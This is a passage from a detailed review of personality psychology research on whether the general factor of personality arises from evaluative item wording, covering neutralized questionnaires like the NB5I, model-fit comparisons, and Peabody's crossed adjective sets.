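The rewriting experiments of 2009 and 2013 only made questionnaires more neutral. In *Is the general factor of personality based on evaluative responding?* (2016), Bäckström and Björklund also made neutral items evaluative again and checked whether the general factor came back.

### Three versions of a questionnaire

In the hierarchical model, the general factor and the five traits depend on each other. A questionnaire that measures the traits should therefore also show the general factor, and anything that changes the size of the general factor should also affect the traits. Bäckström and Björklund tried to change the general factor without changing the traits by varying how evaluative the items were.

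They first estimated a general factor in a standard questionnaire and found it robust. In a version with neutralized items, the factor was unreliable. When they reworded the neutralized version to make it evaluative, the general factor reappeared. They attribute its return to the added evaluative wording and recommend that researchers use measures other than personality questionnaires to test whether a general factor exists.

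Doctors use the same logic when they stop a suspected drug, see a rash clear up, and then give the drug again. If the rash returns, coincidence is a poor explanation. Here, too, the second change helps because most rival explanations of the first fall predict no recovery:

| If this alone made the general factor fade | Then after the second rewriting |
|---|---|
| The items no longer invited flattering answers | it should return |
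| The neutral items were vague or clumsy | it should stay weak |
| The standard version was unusually cohesive by chance | it should stay weak |
| The neutral items had lost content that the traits share | it should stay weak, unless the new wording puts that content back |

The return of the factor shows that evaluative wording can produce a general factor, but the factor in the standard questionnaire might still have had another source. The first rewriting could have removed a real trait, and the second could have introduced a different factor through flattering wording. If the same people scored high on both the original and the restored factor, that would be evidence against this possibility.

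The exception in the last row of the table is also hard to rule out. Changing "Have a need to help others" back to "Love to help others" would restore warmth as well as praise, and competence could return with praise in the same way. In *Five-Factor Personality Inventories Have a Competence-Related Higher-Order Factor Due to Item Phrasing*, the Lund group found that this competence element is best modelled as a general factor, not as partly tied to individual traits. The reversal is therefore strong evidence that wording controls the general factor, but weaker evidence that praise alone is responsible.

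Anyone who defends the hierarchical model now has to argue that the neutral scales fail to measure part of the traits.

### The Neutralized Big Five Inventory

By 2020 the Lund group had a full neutral questionnaire, the Neutralized Big Five Inventory (NB5I). Its items are rewritten from the IPIP-300, the 300-item form of the IPIP-NEO. The NB5I divides each trait into four narrower scales, called facets. Conscientiousness, for instance, consists of self-efficacy, orderliness, dutifulness and achievement striving. Each of the 20 facets has six items, for a total of 120.

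Bäckström reports that the group spent several years developing a full-length neutral questionnaire because they kept improving the items in response to new people's answers. The later results therefore come from both rewriting and repeated testing. The NB5I's five trait scales have reliabilities close to 0.90, so measurement error is a much smaller concern than it was in 2013.

The NB5I has Swedish and English versions, with the same facets but different items. The group did not simply translate one into the other, because an item that sounds neutral in one culture may sound like praise or blame in another. For new languages, the Lund researchers recommend adjusting the items until their mean ratings lie near the midpoint of the scale. Bäckström and colleagues later reported that ratings on the NB5I are normally distributed, which suggests that few respondents score near either end.

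### How neutral the new items are

In the first study of their 2020 paper, the Lund researchers asked 50 students to rate how desirable the items were on a scale from 1 (undesirable) to 9 (desirable), with 5 as neutral. Each student rated only some of the items, so each item had about 29 raters on average. After reversal, the mean rating was 6.55 for the original items and 5.67 for the neutralized items.

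The difference is large, about one standard deviation of the item ratings. On average, the original items were rated 1.55 points above neutral and the neutralized items 0.67 points above it, so the rewriting removed a little under three fifths of the desirability. The second average covers 116 items, so the remaining 0.67 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The remaining desirability is unevenly spread over the traits. The paper lists mean ratings for all 20 facets, and these reproduce the two overall means closely if the list uses a scale from 0 to 8, with 4 as neutral. On that reading, the facets average out as follows, with neuroticism reversed:

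| Trait | Original: points above neutral | Neutralized: points above neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 1.20 | 0.12 |
| Agreeableness | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.81 | 0.59 |
| Emotional stability | 1.66 | 1.15 |
| Openness | 1.21 | 0.68 |

Extraversion lost nine tenths of its desirability, but emotional stability lost less than a third. In 2013, rewriting had failed to weaken the link between emotional stability and self-deception, and the later ratings suggest that the items were a more likely reason than the self-deception scale. After years of work, the group still had not found a neutral way to describe worry and gloom.

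Results also varied by facet. The rewriting overshot for cooperation, which ended slightly below neutral. The new items for seeking variety were about as desirable as the old ones.

The enhancement model can roughly predict the effect of this partial success. If the weight of enhancement, *b*, is proportional to an item's distance from neutral, the rewriting would reduce *b* to 0.67 / 1.55, or 43% of its original value. Correlations between scales depend on *b*², so they would fall to about 19% of their original size. Rewriting can therefore remove most of the general factor even if the items are still noticeably desirable.

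### Subtracting one version from the other

The Lund researchers also examined whether the most desirable items are the ones that reflect the evaluative factor. They measured this factor with an evaluative difference score, which is each person's score on the original items minus their score on the neutralized items for the same traits. The self-ratings came from 1,167 visitors to a Swedish website, of whom 367 answered every item.

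They correlated the answers to each item with the difference score, then compared these correlations with the students' desirability ratings. Across the original items, the two sets of numbers correlated at 0.72, so the better an item sounded to the students, the more closely other people's answers to it tended to follow the difference score. Across the neutralized items, the correlation was only 0.09.

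Only a small part of the drop arises because the neutralized items differ less from one another in desirability, and a narrower range lowers a correlation. If the relation had been as strong among the neutralized items, the narrower range would have lowered the correlation from 0.72 to about 0.61.

A more serious problem is that the difference score is not independent of either version. Suppose that two versions of a scale each have a variance of 1, correlate at 0.80 and differ only by random error. The variance of the difference is then 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.80 = 0.40, and its covariance with the original version is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. The original version therefore correlates with the difference at 0.20 / √0.40, or 0.32, and the neutral version at −0.32, even though neither version contains any evaluation.

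This built-in link pushes all the original items in one direction and all the neutralized items in the other. It doesn't by itself order the original items by desirability, so it can't easily explain the 0.72. But the subtraction keeps whatever the rewriting removed, and if that included warmth or competence, which raters also find desirable, it could also produce the 0.72.

The difference score has a reliability of only 0.58. This weakens every item's correlation with the score by the same proportion, so the pattern across items stays the same. The Lund researchers suggest that correcting for the low reliability would bring the correlations close to 1, but that correction is not appropriate here. The reported 0.72 is already a strong result without it.

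The researchers also ran a better check that avoids the subtraction. They fitted a bifactor model to the original questionnaire alone, with one general factor that could affect all 20 facets directly. The facets had a mean loading of 0.44 on this factor, so it would produce a correlation of about 0.44², or 0.19, between two typical facets from different traits. Facets that the students had found more desirable loaded more strongly, with a correlation of 0.79 between desirability and loading. With only 20 facets, the margin of error for this correlation runs from about 0.53 to 0.91, but even the lower end is substantial.

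When the researchers tried the same model on the neutralized facets, the calculation did not reach a stable solution. After fixing several values in advance, they obtained a factor with very little variance. Some facets loaded positively on it and others negatively, which is not the pattern of a general factor of personality.

### Does a general factor improve the fit?

In the second study, the researchers compared the NB5I with several standard questionnaires. They fitted four models to the correlations among each questionnaire's facets:

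- Five independent traits, with each facet depending only on its own trait.
- The same five traits with a general factor above them.
- The same five traits with two factors above them, following Digman.
- A bifactor model, with an evaluative factor beside the five traits.

They judged the models mainly by the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 minus the ratio of a model's misfit to the misfit of a baseline model that assumes the variables are uncorrelated. The CFI is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for the baseline. If adding a general factor raises the CFI by 0.02, the factor accounts for a further 2% of the baseline's misfit. The Lund researchers counted only gains above 0.02 as substantive.

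| Questionnaire | People | CFI, five independent traits | Gain from a general factor | Share of remaining misfit removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NB5I, English | 737 | 0.862 | 0.013 | 9% |
| NB5I, Swedish | 705 | 0.844 | 0.006 | 4% |
| IPIP-300, Swedish | 1,266 | 0.564 | 0.118 | 27% |
| Big Five Inventory-2 | 249 | 0.722 | 0.113 | 41% |
| Goldberg's markers, less popular half, Swedish | 6,044 | 0.852 | 0.062 | 42% |
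| Goldberg's markers, more popular half, Swedish | 6,044 | 0.817 | 0.125 | 68% |
| Goldberg's markers, less popular half, US | 501 | 0.888 | 0.033 | 29% |
| Goldberg's markers, more popular half, US | 501 | 0.829 | 0.096 | 56% |
| NEO-PI-R, norm sample | 1,000 | 0.581 | 0.048 | 11% |
| NEO-PI-R, second US sample | 857 | 0.561 | 0.031 | 7% |

Only the two versions of the NB5I fall below 0.02. The closest comparison is between the English NB5I and a standard questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory-2, because the 249 people who completed the standard questionnaire were also in the larger NB5I sample. The general factor improved the fit of the Big Five Inventory-2 almost nine times as much as that of the English NB5I.

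A gain below 0.02 does not mean that the correlations have gone. The researchers note that every gain above 0.01 was statistically significant, which includes the 0.013 for the English version. A simplified questionnaire shows how large the remaining correlations might be. Let each of five traits have four facets that correlate at 0.50, and let every pair of trait scales correlate at *r*. In the usual maximum-likelihood measure, the misfit of the model with independent traits is then

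−4 ln(1 − *r*) − ln(1 + 4*r*),

and the misfit of the baseline is this amount plus 5.82. The gain from adding a general factor is the first figure divided by the second:

| Correlation between trait scales, *r* | Gain in CFI |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.004 |
| 0.10 | 0.014 |
| 0.12 | 0.020 |
| 0.20 | 0.050 |
| 0.27 | 0.083 |
| 0.33 | 0.116 |

In this simplified case, the threshold of 0.02 corresponds to trait scales that correlate at 0.12. The NB5I's gains would correspond to correlations of roughly 0.10 and 0.06, and the IPIP-300's gain to one of about 0.33. Real questionnaires are less regular, so these are rough equivalents. They suggest that neutralization removed most of what the traits had in common. A small remainder is to be expected, because the items were still somewhat desirable.

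Van der Linden and colleagues, who regard the general factor as a real trait, object that neutral wording makes it smaller but never eliminates it. Their review cites only the 2009 experiment on this point. The general factor in the English NB5I is statistically detectable, which supports their claim that it is not eliminated. But they also write that a relevant amount of shared variance remains, which is hard to defend when the correlations are around 0.10 or less.

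### Weak spots in the comparison

The NB5I compares less well in the last column of the larger table, which shows how much of the misfit left by five independent traits disappears when a general factor is added. The figure for the English NB5I is 9%, similar to the NEO-PI-R's 7% and 11%. The NEO-PI-R fits the five-trait model so badly that adding a general factor removes only a small part of the misfit. The Lund researchers suspect that many of its facets belong to more than one trait.

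With five independent traits, none of the questionnaires reaches a CFI of 0.90, which analysts commonly treat as a minimum. When the starting model fits this poorly, an added general factor may account for correlations unrelated to evaluation, such as those from the blended facets that Ashton and colleagues describe. The figures are also not fully comparable across questionnaires. For Goldberg's markers, the researchers analysed random bundles of three or four items, which average out the peculiarities of single items and probably improve the fit of the five-trait model.

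When the researchers used a bifactor model, which let each facet have its own loading on the evaluative factor, the CFI of the NB5I rose by 0.048 in English and 0.036 in Swedish. (The paper's text misprints these gains as 0.48 and 0.23.) Both gains exceed the researchers' threshold of 0.02, so by their own standard the evaluative factor made a substantive contribution to their neutral questionnaire.

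They nevertheless conclude that it is not a general factor, because the gains shrink to 0.007 and 0.003 in a stricter model where all facets have the same loading. They reason that a model with 20 free loadings can fit any leftover correlations between particular facets, whereas a general influence should affect all of them.

Equal loadings are a demanding requirement, though. In the IPIP-300, which clearly has a general factor, the gain from the bifactor model fell from 0.195 to 0.048 when the loadings had to be equal. An evaluative factor should have unequal loadings, since some facets sound much better than others. The mixture of positive and negative loadings in the first study is therefore better evidence for the researchers' conclusion than the failure of the equal-loadings model, but that evidence comes only from the Swedish version.

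Model fit also does little to show what the general factor is in standard questionnaires. For the Big Five Inventory-2, the CFI was 0.835 with a general factor above the traits and 0.841 with an evaluative factor of equal loadings beside them. The researchers accept that these figures allow either interpretation. There was less support for Digman's two factors. Where the estimation ran smoothly, placing two factors above the traits instead of one raised the CFI by at most 0.014.

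### Choosing milder items or rewriting them

The 2013 experiment did not settle how much one could achieve just by picking the mildest items from an ordinary questionnaire. The comparison of Goldberg's markers partly answers this question.

The researchers took a 100-item version of the markers from the International Personality Item Pool and, without changing any wording, split it by popularity into the 50 items with the highest mean ratings and the 50 with the lowest. In the Swedish sample, the gain from a general factor was 0.125 for the more popular half and 0.062 for the less popular half. Since the same 6,044 people answered both halves, differences between samples can't explain the gap. In the smaller American sample, the gains were 0.096 and 0.033, respectively.

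The researchers made the opposite change to the NEO-PI-R and got a similar result. When they kept only the four most popular of its six facets for each trait, the gain rose from 0.048 to 0.099 in the norm sample and from 0.031 to 0.072 in the second sample.

Popular items thus strengthen the general factor even without rewriting. But the less popular half of the markers still had a general factor above the threshold in both samples, while the NB5I did not. Choosing milder items therefore seems to reduce the general factor less than rewriting them does, perhaps because even the mildest half of an evaluative questionnaire contains many items that imply praise or blame.

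The size of that advantage is uncertain. The researchers' split required them to keep half of all the items, and someone with a larger pool could be more selective. In the American sample, an evaluative factor with equal loadings improved the fit of the less popular half by only 0.009, slightly more than the 0.007 for the English NB5I. The Swedish data clearly favor rewriting items over selecting them, but the American data do so only weakly.

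### Tests outside Lund

No team outside Lund appears to have published a replication of the neutralization experiments or of the 2016 reversal. Independent replication matters here because the same small group wrote the neutral items, ran the comparisons and set the threshold for a substantive gain. It would be easy to do, since the NB5I is free to use and the group has put the data from its 2020 studies online.

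Researchers elsewhere have studied existing items without rewording them. In *Assessing the Evaluative Content of Personality Questionnaires Using Bifactor Models*, Biderman, McAbee and colleagues (2018) analysed answers to a short form of the NEO and to a HEXACO questionnaire, using a model with a general factor and separate factors for positively and negatively worded items. The loadings on all of these factors correlated with independent estimates of how good or bad the items sounded. This agrees with the Lund finding that desirable facets load more strongly on the general factor, and extends it to single items and to a questionnaire with six traits.

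*Correlations between person-descriptive items are predictable* reports a series of pre-registered tests, for which researchers commit to a hypothesis and an analysis beforehand. The hypothesis is that multiplying two items' desirability values, measured from the neutral midpoint, predicts the correlation between the items. Two flattering or two unflattering items have a positive product and should correlate positively, while a flattering and an unflattering item have a negative product and should correlate negatively. If either item is neutral, the product is zero.

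This is the enhancement model with a separate weight for each item, so the correlation is *b*₁ × *b*₂ instead of *b*². But the hypothesis has a different explanation, which starts from the rater's attitude towards the person described and applies to ratings of other people as well as to self-ratings. In a self-rating, that attitude is how much people like themselves, so Jack's scores could rise together across all five traits even if he had no wish to impress anyone.

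## Word sets that separate description from praise

In an ordinary questionnaire, flattering items usually describe behaviours that one person could easily combine. Someone who helps strangers can also be punctual, so a positive correlation between two such items may come from their flattering wording or from how people actually behave. In 1967, four decades before the Lund group began rewriting items, the psychologist Dean Peabody found a way to separate these two explanations. He used words that clearly praise or blame, but chose them so that words with the same value described opposite behaviour.

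### Four words and two contrasts

One of Peabody's sets is thrifty, stingy, generous and extravagant, and another is cautious, timid, bold and rash. Saucier, Ostendorf and Peabody (2001) explain in *The Non-Evaluative Circumplex of Personality Adjectives* that cautious and bold differ mainly in description, as do timid and rash, while cautious and timid differ mainly in evaluation, as do bold and rash.

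The enhancement model from the first section shows what such a set can reveal. Let the trait be a tendency to hold on to money, with weight *a*, and let *b* again be the weight of enhancement. Each word then has its own pair of signs:

- thrifty = +*a* × trait + *b* × enhancement + error
- stingy = +*a* × trait − *b* × enhancement + error
- generous = −*a* × trait + *b* × enhancement + error
- extravagant = −*a* × trait − *b* × enhancement + error

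The correlation between any two words is the product of their lines, averaged over people. In the table, *a*² + *b*² = 0.40, an illustrative value.

| Pair of words | Correlation in the model | Content only | Evaluation only | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifty and stingy | *a*² − *b*² | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Generous and extravagant | *a*² − *b*² | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Thrifty and generous | *b*² − *a*² | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
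| Stingy and extravagant | *b*² − *a*² | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Thrifty and extravagant | −(*a*² + *b*²) | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Generous and stingy | −(*a*² + *b*²) | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

If people answer according to content, those who call themselves thrifty will also admit to being stingy, whereas people who answer according to evaluation will call themselves both thrifty and generous.

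The last two rows show why ordinary questionnaires can't separate content from evaluation. A typical scale opposes a good word to a bad word that also describes the opposite behaviour, such as thrifty to extravagant, and the correlation between those words is the same whatever the mixture of content and evaluation. If a researcher built two scales from the set, one running from thrifty to extravagant and the other from generous to stingy, their covariance would be 4(*b*² − *a*²), which is zero when content and evaluation weigh equally. The scales would then look like two independent traits, although both reflect the same trait and the same enhancement. Saucier and colleagues make this point about cautious versus rash and bold versus timid, which typical personality scales treat as separate constructs.

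With all four words, a researcher can measure the trait and enhancement separately. The trait score adds the answers to thrifty and stingy and subtracts those to generous and extravagant, which cancels enhancement. The enhancement score adds the answers to thrifty and generous and subtracts those to stingy and extravagant, which cancels the trait. Because each score adds two answers and subtracts two, a habit of agreeing with everything also cancels.

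### What Peabody's judges inferred

Peabody's early evidence came from trait inferences, in which a judge learns that someone has one trait and estimates how likely that person is to have others. These judgments reflect people's ideas about which traits go together, and only indirectly how they describe themselves. When Peabody controlled for evaluation, two descriptive dimensions appeared repeatedly. One runs from tight to loose impulse control, with thrifty and stingy at the tight end. The other runs from assertive to unassertive, with bold and rash at the assertive end.

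Judgements about nationalities gave a similar result. In *Group Judgments In The Philippines*, Peabody (1968) had Filipinos and Chinese residents of the Philippines rate their own and each other's groups, as well as Americans and Japanese, on 14 pairs of scales that separated description from evaluation. The raters from the two groups tended to agree about what each group was like but disagree about how good it was. For instance, both could see the Chinese as tightly controlling their impulses but differ over whether to admire this. An ordinary scale from thrifty to extravagant would have mixed the description they agreed on with the evaluation they disputed.

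Evaluation also matters. *Evaluative And Descriptive Aspects In Personality Perception* (1970) reappraised the available evidence, including data from other researchers, and found that evaluative and descriptive relations were of comparable importance across many traits. This matches the column in the table above that gives both equal weight, where thrifty correlates with neither stingy nor generous.

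### How much of the usual structure is evaluation

Peabody's dimensions and the Big Five can describe the same data. In *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, Peabody and Goldberg (1989) analysed seven data sets with 57 two-ended scales chosen to represent common trait words. They found variants of the Big Five in all seven. They also transformed the three largest factors into one dimension of general evaluation and two descriptive ones. Rotating the axes of a factor solution doesn't change how well it reproduces the correlations, so finding the Big Five doesn't show that evaluation is absent.

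Researchers usually choose among these positions by looking for simple structure, in which each item loads strongly on one factor and hardly at all on the others. Pettersson and Turkheimer (2010), in *Item selection, evaluation, and simple structure in personality data*, examined how much simple structure personality data have. They used two sets of self-ratings, one on relatively unselected trait words and the other on a carefully constructed questionnaire. A factor solution always looks somewhat orderly, so they compared the solution from each set with solutions from data simulated to have either strong or weak simple structure.

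The unselected words showed little simple structure, and the questionnaire showed a moderate amount. In both, much of that structure came from a strong dimension of positive versus negative evaluation. One possible reason is that trait words cluster towards the good and bad ends of this dimension, with few in the neutral zone. An axis through such a cluster gives a tidy pattern of loadings even if the words describe quite different things.

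The difference between the two data sets also matters because questionnaire writers keep items that load cleanly on one factor. Some of a finished questionnaire's tidy structure comes from that selection, so a clean five-factor pattern is modest evidence about how traits are organized in people.

Saucier and colleagues measured how closely the largest dimension follows evaluation. They used self-ratings on 435 English adjectives from 320 American students, 316 of whom also rated someone they knew well and liked. They also used ratings on 430 German adjectives from 393 adults and 382 of their acquaintances. In each data set, they correlated the adjectives' loadings on the first unrotated factor with desirability ratings by independent judges. The correlations were 0.94 and 0.95 for self-ratings, and 0.93 and 0.97 for ratings of others.

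Ratings of others suggest that the first factor isn't only self-flattery, because people have less reason to flatter an acquaintance than themselves. But even a correlation of 0.97 can't rule out a real general trait, because desirable words would also load on the first factor if good qualities truly occurred together. Separating the two explanations requires words for which the good qualities conflict.

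### The general factor on crossed words

Pettersson, Turkheimer and colleagues (2012), in *The General Factor of Personality and Evaluation*, applied such words to the general factor directly. They gave 619 participants 120 adjectives in 30 sets of four, balanced for content and value. The set for achievement striving, for example, was:

| | Approving | Disapproving |
|---|---|---|
| Strives hard | driven | workaholic |
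| Strives little | easy-going | unambitious |

An exploratory analysis gave six factors that resembled the Big Five. Pettersson and colleagues then extracted a higher-order factor from these six, and at first it looked like the general factor of personality.

They next used a Schmid–Leiman transformation, which traces a higher-order factor back to individual items. It calculates an item's loading on the general factor by multiplying the item's loading on each lower factor by that factor's loading on the general factor, then adding the products. The general factor grouped words of similar value but opposite content, a pattern the trait labels had hidden. For example, "unambitious" and "workaholic" both fell at its negative pole.

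This combination is hard to reconcile with the theory that evolution favoured people high on the general factor because they behave in socially desirable ways. A disposition to strive should separate the unambitious from the workaholics, whereas a tendency to accept or reject unflattering words would group them together.

Pettersson and colleagues modelled the evaluative factor separately. The remaining factors grouped words that were similar in content but differed in how favourable they were, such as "driven" and "workaholic", and correlated only slightly with one another. This agrees with the Lund finding that traits correlate much less once evaluative wording is removed, although here the researchers did not rewrite any items.

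A supporter of the general factor can still reply by equating it with ego-resiliency, as some researchers do. Ego-resiliency is the capacity to tighten or relax self-control as a situation demands. A resilient person might truthfully be driven at work and easy-going at home, while a less resilient one might drift for months and then work compulsively. On this reading, the disapproving words describe excess or bad timing, and both could apply to someone who lacks flexibility. Self-ratings on single adjectives can't rule this out, because they don't record when or where a person behaves in each way. But a supporter who takes this view can no longer describe the general factor simply as more of every good trait.

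The crossed words also leave open whether people answer this way to impress others or because of how much they like themselves.

Pettersson's (2012) dissertation, *Evaluation is a Confound in Personality Measurment*, extended the approach to other kinds of self-description. When he separated evaluation from emotion words, positive feelings grouped with anger. Both may involve moving towards something, a similarity that a scale from pleasant to unpleasant feelings would obscure. Among markers of personality disorder, the remaining factors had negative traits at both ends, as one would expect if a person can go wrong in opposite directions. Pettersson also reports that the non-evaluative traits were related more sensibly to everyday behaviour and interests.

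"More sensible" depends on a researcher's expectations, so these results are weaker evidence than a clear gain in prediction would be. A test with less room for interpretation did not support Pettersson's expectation that evaluation was hiding links between specific genes and personality. The traits accounted for less than 1% of the variance both before and after he isolated evaluation.

### Neutral words and balanced scales

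In 1994, Gerard Saucier tried two other ways of controlling for evaluation. In the neutral method, he analysed only adjectives that were already fairly neutral. In the covariate method, he used the desirability values of all the adjectives to predict each person's ratings, then analysed the differences between the actual and predicted ratings. If someone rates himself higher on every word in proportion to how good it sounds, the covariate method removes the excess.

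Saucier found four descriptive factors, which combined the good end of one Big Five trait with the bad end of another, such as high agreeableness with low conscientiousness. Saucier and colleagues later focused on the two largest and showed that they lie in the same plane as Peabody's two dimensions, rotated by about 45 degrees. Three ways of handling evaluation, applied to adjectives selected independently in two languages, thus produced much the same descriptive content.

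To measure that plane, Saucier and colleagues built eight scales arranged in a circle. They balanced good and bad words so that each scale was neutral on average, even if its individual words were not. The tight scale, for example, includes thorough, efficient and thrifty but also stern, cold and unaffectionate. When desirability was rated from 1 to 9, with 5 as neutral, the eight scales averaged between 5.04 and 5.27. The Lund group's neutralized items averaged 5.67, also on a 9-point scale. Balancing words therefore came closer to neutral than years of rewriting items did, although the raters and the kind of item differed.

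None of the eight scales correlated above 0.15 with an index of how closely a person's answers followed desirability. Together, however, the scales had a multiple correlation of 0.34 with that index, explaining about 12% of its variance. A set of scales can therefore retain some evaluative content even when each scale appears almost free of it.

If non-evaluative scales remove self-flattery, people and their acquaintances should agree better on them. Saucier and colleagues tested this with 361 Germans, using sets of six adjectives:

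| Sets of adjectives | Agreement between self and acquaintance | Corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| Non-evaluative | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Big Five | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| First unrotated component | 0.44 | 0.59 |

The uncorrected advantage over the Big Five is small, and the choice of traits can explain it. The non-evaluative sets draw mostly on extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, and agreement for the Big Five sets that measure those traits also averages about 0.56. The case for non-evaluative words therefore depends on the correction, which raises two of their eight sets to 1.00. Saucier and colleagues themselves warn against taking the corrected values uncritically. Acquaintances agreed with self-ratings at 0.44 even on the most evaluative words, which would be surprising if evaluation were only self-flattery.

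### Lowering evaluation or opposing it to content

Neutralized items may correlate more weakly because they are less evaluative, but noise or lost content could also explain the drop. Crossed word sets keep evaluation at full strength and separate it from description. For example, "unambitious" and "workaholic" are both unflattering but describe opposite tendencies. If people who accept one also tend to accept the other, lost content can't be the reason, because nobody has removed any, and noise would only weaken the pattern.

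The crossed design also measures evaluation directly, from words that were there all along, whereas the Lund difference score may include lost content.

But crossed words are only approximately balanced. "Generous" usually means giving to other people, while "extravagant" can mean spending on oneself. If approving words tend to describe moderate behaviour and disapproving words excessive behaviour, some of the apparent difference in evaluation is a difference in behaviour. Rewriting full sentences gives researchers more control over these details than choosing among existing adjectives. It also produces items they can use individually, whereas crossed words cancel enhancement only when scored together.

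### Traits without an approving word

The method requires a good and a bad word for the same behaviour, and many traits have only one of the two. A set for cruelty would need a word that approves of making others suffer. *Tough* and *stern* sound better than *cruel*, but a person can be either without hurting anyone. Kindness is only a little easier. *Soft* is a critical word for it, but suggests giving way more than helping.

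If the set contains only *kind* and *cruel*, the model gives a correlation of −(*a*² + *b*²), and the researcher can't tell how much of it comes from content and how much from evaluation.

Peabody's 1967 study used only adjectives whose descriptive and evaluative aspects he could separate. Peabody (1984), in *Personality Dimensions Through Trait Inferences*, added the omitted words for achievement and affiliation, using ten undergraduates' inferences about 120 traits. He then found three larger descriptive dimensions, so the two earlier ones had depended partly on which words he could separate in this way.

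Saucier and colleagues likewise accept that researchers probably can't measure some traits non-evaluatively. For example, an axis from warm to cold is plainly evaluative, so they made it neutral by adding conscientiousness to the cold end and a lack of it to the warm end. Their loose scale, which includes affectionate and disorganized, is neutral on average but no longer measures warmth alone. It correlates 0.33 with agreeableness and −0.55 with conscientiousness.

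The evidence from word sets that cross description with praise is strongest for traits such as spending, caution and ambition, where people can reasonably disagree about how much is good. A real general trait of decency would be clearest in cruelty, treachery and their opposites, but these have the fewest complete sets of words.

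## Whether rewritten items measure the same traits

Crossed word sets can't provide a full neutral questionnaire, because too many traits lack either an approving or a disapproving word. Rewritten sentences can, if they still describe the original traits. Bäckström says the guiding principle of the Lund project is that each new phrasing should reduce an item's desirability "without distorting its content". Two of the group's examples show how hard that is.

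### Two rewritten sentences

"Like order" became "Am only pleased if things are put in systematic order", which makes order a condition for being pleased. A tidy person who can relax in a messy room should agree with the original item and disagree with the new one. Someone who is hard to please might agree with the new item for that reason alone. The new item is closer to perfectionism, and it brings in displeasure, which has more to do with low emotional stability than with conscientiousness.

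The rewritten version of "Avoid contact with others" is "Feel at ease even with being alone". Both items count towards introversion, but the first is about behaviour towards other people and the second is about feelings when alone. A sociable woman who enjoys a quiet evening alone would reject the first and accept the second, while a shy, lonely man who avoids people would do the opposite.

This change also affects the scoring, because feeling at ease is a sign of emotional stability. The new item gives calm people points for introversion, whereas the original, if anything, gave those points to anxious people who avoid company. The rewriting could therefore weaken the correlation between extraversion and emotional stability even if both items sounded equally good. Under the evaluative account, removing the praise would also weaken it, so a weaker correlation alone can't show which change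 was responsible.

Two items may not be typical, and each trait score in the NB5I averages 24 items. A better test is whether whole scales still agree with standard scales for the same traits.

### Agreement with standard questionnaires

If two scales measure the same trait, they should correlate strongly, which psychologists call convergent validity. The Lund researchers tested this in the third study of their 2020 comparison of neutral and standard questionnaires, giving 249 English-speaking students the English NB5I, the Big Five Inventory-2 (BFI-2) and the 50 most popular of Goldberg's markers.

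| Trait | NB5I and BFI-2 | NB5I and popular markers | BFI-2 and popular markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Agreeableness | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Emotional stability | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Openness | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The NB5I scales for emotional stability and conscientiousness correlate with their BFI-2 counterparts almost as strongly as the scales of the two standard questionnaires correlate with each other. Extraversion is the exception, as BFI-2 extraversion correlated at 0.45 with NB5I extraversion but at 0.50 with NB5I emotional stability. That difference is within the margin of error for 249 people, but a scale should correlate much more strongly with its counterpart than with a scale for another trait.

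Measurement error can't explain the poor match between the two extraversion scales. Both have reliabilities of about 0.9, so correcting for unreliability raises their correlation only from 0.45 to about 0.51. Fatigue is also an unlikely cause, since the correlation for emotional stability was 0.88 among the same people in the same session.

Removing evaluation from the items would also lower the correlation between the two extraversion scales, but not this far. If the NB5I scale measured the same extraversion as the BFI-2 without any evaluation, a correlation of 0.51 would mean that evaluation made up about three quarters of the reliable variance in BFI-2 extraversion. The researchers' own data are evidence against this. They extracted an evaluative factor from the two standard questionnaires, leaving out emotional stability, and calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely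 two scores are related after removing the part of each that a third score predicts. If evaluation had been obscuring a shared trait, the correlation should have risen sharply, but it rose only from 0.45 to 0.47. The NB5I scale therefore appears to measure a partly different kind of extraversion.

Although extraversion had the lowest correlation, the Lund researchers conclude that the results overall support the convergent validity of the NB5I. They discuss emotional stability more because its NB5I scale correlated with all the other BFI-2 scales, at 0.50 with extraversion and conscientiousness, 0.40 with agreeableness and 0.22 with openness. They suggest that many standard scales reflect both evaluation and emotional stability, and that the neutral emotional stability scale still captures some of the evaluative factor.

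This is plausible because the group's rewriting removed less than a third of that trait's desirability in the Swedish version. Controlling for the evaluative factor also reduced the correlation with BFI-2 extraversion from 0.50 to 0.31. That helps to explain the high correlation of 0.50 but not the low one of 0.45.

Some of the mismatch may come from the choice of facets. The NB5I measures extraversion through activity, friendliness, cheerfulness and excitement seeking. The BFI-2 also includes items on being dominant and acting as a leader, which none of the four NB5I facets covers. Even the original items for those four facets might therefore not fully agree with the BFI-2. The researchers didn't report that comparison, which would have separated the effect of rewriting items from that of selecting facets.

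The Swedish NB5I has the same facets as the English version but different items, and its extraversion scale matched the popular markers more closely. In a sample of 3,050 Swedes, the correlation was 0.69, rising to 0.83 after the researchers controlled for the evaluative factor. The corresponding English figures were 0.55 and 0.60. The samples differed, and the Swedish version had eight items per facet rather than six, but reliability was high in both. The wording of the English items is therefore a likely cause of much of the mismatch, and neutralization need not change extraversion as much as it did in English.

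### Life satisfaction and discriminant validity

A questionnaire should also have discriminant validity, meaning that each scale correlates only weakly with measures that in theory have little to do with its trait. The Lund researchers examined this with a five-item life satisfaction scale, which they expected to be related mainly to emotional stability, conscientiousness and extraversion.

The table gives the correlations with life satisfaction, first as observed and then after the researchers controlled for the evaluative factor.

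| Trait | NB5I | NB5I, controlled | BFI-2 | BFI-2, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Agreeableness | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Emotional stability | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Openness | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.08 |

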